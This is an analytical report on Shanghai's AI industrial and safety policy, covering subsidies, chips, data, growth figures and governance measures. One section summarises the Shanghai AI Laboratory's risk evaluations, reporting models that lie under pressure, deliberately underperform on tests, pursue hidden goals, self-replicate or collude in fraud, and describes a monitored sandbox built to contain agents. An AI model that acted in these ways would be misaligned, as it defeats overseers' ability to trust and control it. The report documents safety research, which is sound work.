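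The real payment could be smaller. The company on the sample form used only 88 percent of the chip-days it rented, and the commission uses the form both to calculate the subsidy and to check it. If officials paid only for chips in use, the compute subsidy would drop to about 611,000 yuan.

Outlook Weekly describes a scheme in which firms "use first, pay later" and receive support without applying. Some firms may not need to apply, since compute suppliers can file claims for their customers. A firm that applies by itself must provide an audit report, bank receipts and computer logs accurate to the second. It cannot claim for costs that other city funds have already covered or for purchases from an affiliated company. The rule on affiliates prevents a group from billing itself to collect the subsidy.

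Tang has since promised AI companies another 1 billion yuan a year over the next five years. In July 2026 the city also offered manufacturers and their suppliers up to 40 million yuan towards renting compute for industrial AI, according to Yicai Global (2026).

These sums are large for a start-up but small for the industry. If vouchers cover 30 percent of rent, 600 million yuan supports 2 billion yuan of rent. Shanghai's AI cloud companies took in 23.97 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 alone, 69 percent more than a year earlier, according to 沈. A particular start-up's survival may depend on the vouchers, but they cannot explain much of that growth.

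### Chips and US export controls

US restrictions on sales of the best AI chips to China also limit access to compute. The commission's sample audit report for 2026 lists Nvidia's A100 and H100, which American rules have kept out of China since 2022, alongside Huawei's Ascend 910B. The entries are only examples, but officials evidently expected some applicants to be renting restricted chips.

Many Chinese companies have rented advanced chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Shanghai's developers are therefore likely to depend more on chips already in China and on Chinese-made ones.

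Shanghai pays up to 10 percent of the cost of installing Chinese-made computing equipment. At WAIC 2026 the start-up Dongfang Suanxin showed a chip that is made with an older manufacturing process but that the company says rivals much more advanced chips in efficiency. The Yicai reporter 金 (2026) wrote in *上海人工智能制造业增长21.8%，在WAIC现场找到原因* that China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, had promised to invest more than 25 billion yuan in Shanghai, partly in AI computing centres. In the same article, a partner at the investment firm Qiming predicted two more years of shortages in AI infrastructure.

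### Training data

Developers also need text, images and recordings that they can lawfully use. The 2023 measures set up an alliance of organisations to share such data and gave the Shanghai Data Exchange a section for buying and selling corpora. Data holders often hesitate to sell because buyers can copy files without limit, so the departments promised rules on intellectual property and a way of rewarding contributors.

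The city then backed what it calls China's first company-style platform for collecting, processing and selling corpora. The platform had completed more than 1,800 terabytes of data by July 2025 and had "gathered" 10,000 terabytes by April 2026, according to Outlook Weekly. Gathered data may be raw, so the two figures may not be comparable, and neither measures quality. A terabyte of video can be less useful for training a language model than a few gigabytes of good textbooks. Officials report progress in terabytes, which also makes it hard to check whether the city met its target of about 50 open industry corpora.

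Some of the output is useful. The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality lists a free training corpus in Thai, Russian, Arabic, Korean and Vietnamese, and a dataset of a million recordings of real robots at work. The recordings are valuable because robot developers, unlike chatbot makers, cannot collect their data from the internet.

Buyers who claim corpus vouchers must promise to respect copyright and privacy law and to follow a standard for building corpora. If an inspection finds a breach, they must return the money. This gives the city some leverage over data practices, but only at firms that want the subsidy.

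The value of the corpus market remains unclear. The economy commission said that revenue at leading compute and corpus companies had multiplied in the first half of 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *上半年，上海三大先导产业制造业产值同比增长14.5%* (2026). It gave no starting figure and did not separate corpus revenue from compute revenue.

### Growth and its causes

Shanghai had 394 AI companies with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan in 2025. Their combined "industry scale" exceeded 637 billion yuan, up 39.5 percent from 2024, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai set to host record world AI event* (2026). Output from AI manufacturing, which covers hardware and excludes most model companies, rose 24.8 percent in the first three quarters of 2026, according to *前三季度上海GDP增长5.5% 三大先导产业制造业产值同比增长17.1%* by the Jiefang Daily reporter 吴 (2026).

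The headline figure warrants caution. In January 2026 the economy commission had estimated the 2025 total at just over 550 billion yuan, with growth of more than 30 percent, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026). The later figure is almost 90 billion yuan higher, and officials do not seem to have explained why. They may have received fuller returns or widened the definition of an AI company. The number of companies is also odd, because Jin reported the same 394 for March 2025. The city's AI plan of December 2021 gave a total of 1,149 "key" AI companies at the end of 2020, evidently by a looser standard, so comparing the two totals does not show whether the sector has grown or shrunk.

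Shanghai had 169 registered large models by June 2026, about a fifth of China's total, according to 胥 and 缪's *上海上半年GDP增速5.6%，全国并列第三，三组数据窥见新动能提速* (2026). Registration does not measure a model's quality, and Shanghai does not lead on quality despite three years of support for large models. The best model in the world with downloadable weights in December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Its developer, Moonshot, is in Beijing. This ranking does not show how far behind MiniMax, StepFun and the Laboratory are.

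The city argues that its policies on laboratories, incubators, funds, compute and data reinforce one another. Ma Haiqian, of a research institute under the city's planning commission, told 胥 and 缪 that the growth was no accident and that earlier investment was now producing results. But Ma's first explanation was the worldwide boom in AI and new energy, which would have benefited a city with many chip and AI companies under almost any policy. To separate the effects of policy from those of the boom, a researcher would have to compare companies that received support with similar ones that did not, and no such study seems to exist.

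Infinigence, a beneficiary of this support that supplies computing power to AI developers, had seven employees when it moved into the Mosu Space incubator and more than 200 two years later. Its chief executive, Xia Lixue, told Fan in *How Shanghai is pairing policy and clustering to scale artificial intelligence* that the company owed its growth less to individual subsidies than to having suppliers, engineers and computing power close by. This suggests that the incubator helped more than the vouchers did, since the city and the district created the cluster Xia praised.

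## Measures on AI safety and governance

A Chinese city has limited power to regulate AI. National bodies write the main rules on generative AI and ethics review, and Article 1 of the 2022 Regulations bases Shanghai's own law on national laws and administrative regulations. The city can add detail, run trials and promote its own standards, and its offices apply many of the national rules to local companies. For example, Shanghai's cyberspace administration handles the filings that national rules require for large models.

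In April 2026, ten national agencies issued ethics review measures that give local officials more to do. According to the translation by Geopolitechs, the measures cover AI research and development that could threaten human dignity, health, public order or the environment. Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that do such work must set up ethics committees.

The start-up with the tumour-marking tool, for example, would need its committee's approval. The project leader would submit a technical plan, the data sources, an ethical risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members would meet to consider matters such as bias in the training data, whether users can intervene, and whether mistakes can be traced through the logs. They would normally have 30 days to decide, would review the project at least once a year, and could suspend or end it. A company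 without a suitable committee must hire an outside "service centre", which local authorities may help to set up.

Projects on a list set by national ministries also need a second review by outside experts. For most local companies, Shanghai's authorities would assemble the experts, who have 30 days to report. Geopolitechs notes that highly autonomous decision-making already counts as high-risk under national rules. Software that diagnosed cancer without a doctor might therefore need the second review, while software that only marks scans for a doctor might not.

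These duties are firmer than anything in Articles 65 and 66 of the 2022 Regulations, but Shanghai only administers them. The city's main official accounts of its AI policy in the summer of 2026 do not mention any project it stopped or company it penalised.

### The Shanghai Declaration

Chen released the Shanghai Declaration at WAIC on 4 July 2024, according to *Call for international cooperation in growth and governance of AI* (Zhu, 2024), which described the declaration as representing China's stance on AI. *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (Cai, 2024) traced it to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles China announced in 2023. The declaration is more a part of national diplomacy than of municipal policy.

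The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) has five parts: development, safety, governance, public participation and social well-being. The development section contains promises of joint research, fair distribution of AI infrastructure and attention to AI's effect on jobs. It also includes a call for countries to "avoid technical barriers", which suits China because it faces American restrictions on chips.

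The part on safety mostly covers data protection, cybersecurity, disinformation and criminal use. It encourages governments to test AI systems according to their risk level and to set up ethics reviews, and it recommends "self-discipline norms" for industry. The part on governance supports the United Nations as the main channel for global rules and a stronger voice for developing countries.

The Declaration's commitments are not binding. It states throughout what "we" agree to do but lists no signatories, sets no deadlines and creates no body to check on progress. Its last paragraph expresses hope for "positive responses from governments, sci-tech communities, industrial communities" and others. The only direct quotation from Chen at WAIC uses almost the same words, so he was evidently presenting the agreed text, which makes the quotation weaker evidence of his own opinions than it first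 appears.

In *Shanghai to Promote Safe AI Development, Become Leading Hub* (Jin and Qian, 2024), Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institute for International Studies says the Declaration is rare among such initiatives in putting the development of the AI industry before security. Its first two parts follow that order, although the introduction asks for development "while ensuring safety". The article gives no reason for the order.

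Two years later, Fudan University professor Gao Qiqi offered a reason when discussing the 2026 Opinions in Shanghai Observer's *After the Plenum* (2026). Gao argued that development is the precondition for governance, drawing partly on the Marxist theory that the forces of production determine the relations of production, which Gao says include most of AI governance. Gao also made a practical argument that China could not take an effective part in global AI governance until DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and other Chinese developers had made major advances.

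This plausibly explains why a country with a weak AI industry struggles to influence international rules, but it is a poor reason to delay safety duties for companies. A regulator can require a developer to test a model even if the model is not world-leading. Gao seems to accept part of this objection, since the same article calls good governance a precondition for healthy development and suggests that Anthropic's research on governance and interpretability helped it build better models.

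The Declaration's most visible results have been institutions. 看看新闻's *贡献“上海方案” 以AI之力促全球普惠向善* (2026) lists a centre for industrial AI and a centre for cooperation among the BRICS countries that have since opened in Shanghai. The 2025 conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan that covers safety in more detail, including shared testing platforms and safety guidelines for open-source developers. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety consultancy, pointed out that the plan named no government body to carry it out.

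### The Laboratory's risk research

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone much further than the city government in defining what would make an AI system too dangerous. At WAIC 2024 its director, Zhou Bowen, presented a "45-degree law", which holds that developers should improve safety in proportion to capability. The name refers to the diagonal line that progress would follow on a graph of safety against capability.

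*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) explains how thresholds could put the idea into practice. A "red line" marks an extreme risk, and a "yellow line" is an early warning that a model is approaching it. Models below the yellow line need only basic testing, while those above it need stricter safeguards.

In July 2025 the Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for developers based on these lines. A companion report, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), applied it to 18 models. The researchers assessed each danger by considering where a model operates, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. They then sorted the models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release green-zone models with routine monitoring, but should control the release of yellow-zone models and add protections. They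 should suspend development, deployment or both for red-zone models.

| Risk | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers and building working attacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical | Correcting laboratory protocols, hazardous knowledge, refusal of dangerous requests | Yellow zone not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most models in the yellow zone |
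| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure, deliberately doing badly in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to pursue a set goal while secretly pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several AI agents working together on fraud | No zone assigned |

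No model crossed a red line. The biological and chemical result is the least settled, because the researchers wanted more detailed work on possible threats before drawing a conclusion. They also found that safety scores on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion gradually fell in newer models. Safety was falling behind in those areas by the Laboratory's own 45-degree standard.

The results apply to models available by 10 July 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The 18 models came from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The researchers did not include the Laboratory's own Intern models or any from MiniMax or StepFun, so the exercise did not measure the risks of the models that Shanghai has done most to support.

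In 2026 the Laboratory introduced SafeClaw, a platform for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to 新民周刊 (2026), the platform runs each agent in an isolated environment, while a "digital safety officer" monitors for risks and leaks of sensitive data and reports them back to the agent. Yang Chao, a scientist at the Laboratory, compared the platform to a high-walled tank that the agents, which Chinese users call "lobsters", cannot escape. This description comes from the developer, and the magazine did not report any test of the platform.

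The framework remains advisory, and the Laboratory cannot order a developer to stop if its model reaches the red zone. The Laboratory's ideas do reach officials. Concordia AI reported that Huo Fupeng, of China's national planning agency, praised the 45-degree law at WAIC 2025, though Concordia co-wrote the framework and so had an interest in reporting this. Zhou also lectured Shanghai's leaders in August 2026. But the 2022 Regulations predate the thresholds, and official accounts of the 2026 Opinions do not mention the thresholds or any requirement that Shanghai companies run the Laboratory's tests or act on the results.

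### The 2026 Opinions

The Party committee adopted the 2026 Opinions on 24 July, a week after Xi Jinping spoke at WAIC. On 20 July, Chen chaired a meeting of its standing committee on Xi's speech. Yicai reported that the meeting called for stronger supervision of AI safety, a better evaluation system, and more agile and forward-looking regulation. At the full committee's plenum, Chen explained the drafts of the Opinions and two other policy documents, according to Yicai. Officials had presumably drafted most of the text before Xi spoke, since a week is a short time to write three such documents.

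The committee does not seem to have published the full text, but the plenum's resolution summarises it in a few lines. It lists eight tasks for developing AI, from basic research to industrial use. A single sentence on safety governance follows, calling for a better evaluation system, stronger supervision, participation in global governance and more open cooperation.

Most of the available detail comes from commentaries that researchers at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, a state institute, wrote for the city's propaganda bulletin. Their job was to explain the policy, not criticise it, and they sometimes mix its provisions with their own recommendations. The fullest account of the safety provisions is Zhao Caijing's *以高水平安全治理建设人工智能发展和治理创新高地* (2026).

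According to Zhao, the Opinions call for safety indicators for large models and agents, and for a base to develop technical standards for large models. They support research on value alignment (making a model act in line with human values) and on ways to constrain a model's behaviour. The city is also to set up graded regulation in key industries and improve its systems for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. The Opinions also call for ethical guidelines and compliance advice for important fields.

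Most of these provisions assign work to officials and researchers. Graded regulation is the most likely to create duties for companies, but it would require nothing new of a hospital or developer until the legislature or a department had written the rules. City officials had made some progress on standards by then. Gao mentions guidelines for an AI standards system, issued in July 2026 and covering the years to 2028.

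The status of sandboxes is less clear. Zhao describes "sandbox testing" as a way to find a model's inherent risks before regulators deal with them, which suggests an isolated technical environment. Gao recommended that Shanghai set up "AI innovation sandboxes" in selected districts, apparently meaning the trials under relaxed rules that the city was supposed to explore under Article 65. Four years later, an academic sympathetic to the city's policy still proposed them as a next step.

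Zhao also recommends that AI systems in the high-risk fields of government, medicine and finance be assessed before use and monitored afterwards. This would cover the tumour-marking tool and fill part of the gap that Article 65 left. Xu Limei and Li Xianli were vaguer in *坚持创新与治理并重 加快建设全球人工智能创新高地* (2026), published eleven days after the plenum. In the last of their four recommendations, they urged the city to "explore" a model of AI governance suited to a very large city.

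Ding Botao (2026), also of the Academy, describes a city-level leading group that coordinates AI development and governance and holds departments and districts to their tasks. Its official name, the leading group for AI industry work, refers only to industry. A single group can settle disputes between departments quickly, but it leaves the same officials to weigh growth against safety.

### Chen's instructions and the compliance centre

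Chen returned to the Opinions on 25 August 2026, at the study session where Zhou Bowen lectured. Yicai's account paraphrases Chen's remarks under six headings: research, industrial use, support for innovation, talent, safety and international cooperation. On safety, he called for more work on key technologies, a system of graded regulation, and faster development and supply of evaluation standards.

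This is Chen's most specific statement on AI safety that is still easy to find. Unlike in his remarks at WAIC, he named the instruments the city should use. But in the published version he gave no deadline, did not say which department should act and described no duty for companies. He was more detailed on industry, asking for high-performance computing clusters, specialised corpora, government AI agents and support for one-person companies. The investigation of Chen began three months later, too soon to judge whether officials had followed his instructions.

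A more practical measure is the compliance centre for large models at the Mosu Space incubator. 看看新闻 describes it as the first walk-in centre of its kind in Shanghai and says it helps companies with matters ranging from data security to algorithm filing. Small developers probably value this, since they rarely employ specialists in national AI rules. The centre advises companies but has no reported power to inspect them or reject their models.

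Zhao would like the centre to add safety evaluation and ethics review. The national measures of April 2026 would allow a service centre to do some of this, but they bar it from conducting both the first review and the expert re-examination of the same project. The article on service centres does not similarly bar a centre from advising a company and then reviewing its project. If Shanghai combined these two roles, it would need its own safeguard against a centre approving work it had helped prepare.

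### WAICO and Xi's speech

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has its headquarters in Shanghai, where countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, a year after Li Qiang proposed it. In 2025, China announced three aims for the organization: cooperating on innovation, narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries in access to AI, and coordinating governance. None of these aims implies a power to inspect developers or restrict models.

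Xi presented WAICO as a way to meet the needs of developing countries. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he also promised them 5,000 training places over five years, regional centres for applying AI, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system. Shanghai's part is to host WAICO. In August, Chen told city officials to help it begin operating and play its role, an instruction that places no duty on AI companies.

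Analysts disagree about how much WAICO will matter. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of commentaries on the conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China called it a bid to compete with the United States on AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She thought the offer was better than most, but noted that earlier Chinese organisations for governing technology had not been very successful, and she wanted to see more countries join. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thought China's promises would carry weight in countries without leading AI laboratories, but doubted that Beijing would respect other countries' choices when they conflicted with its own political preferences.

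In his speech, Xi also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to address dangers from AI itself, and said that AI must always remain under human control. He referred to "inherent and secondary risks", meaning dangers within AI systems and dangers that follow from their use. In the same passage, he opposed stretching the idea of national security too far, which reads as a complaint about American export controls.

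Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS pointed out that Xi had used the Chinese term for "loss of control" (失控), his first known use of it about AI specifically. She was still unsure that China's leaders were worried about what AI safety researchers call misalignment, in which systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. The day before, an essay in the Party's main theoretical journal had treated human control more broadly, as a matter of preserving people's judgment and power.

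Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group considered the wording more significant. She wrote that leaders' speeches used to leave safety until the end or mention it only in passing, and called its prominence this time a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She attributed the shift to Chinese models now being close to the best in the world, which made their risks harder to dismiss and gave Beijing a reason to show foreign audiences that it shared their concerns. She left open whether action would follow, but Schaefer expected that it would, probably as more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may release.

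Shanghai's response offers some evidence on this dispute. The Opinions, as Zhao describes them, repeat Xi's list of monitoring, warnings and emergency response almost item for item. Their support for alignment research sounds like concern about loss of control, but Zhao's examples of risk are amplified bias, misleading information and conflicts of values, although she acknowledges that developers do not fully determine how a large model behaves. In the reactions to the speech collected in *加快建设人工智能上海高地！* (2026), Dong Yiwen, who heads the city's Party committee for science and technology, promised joint work across departments to prevent AI safety risks. Luo Dajin, the director of the Science and Technology Commission, spoke about algorithms, data and new industries and did not mention safety.
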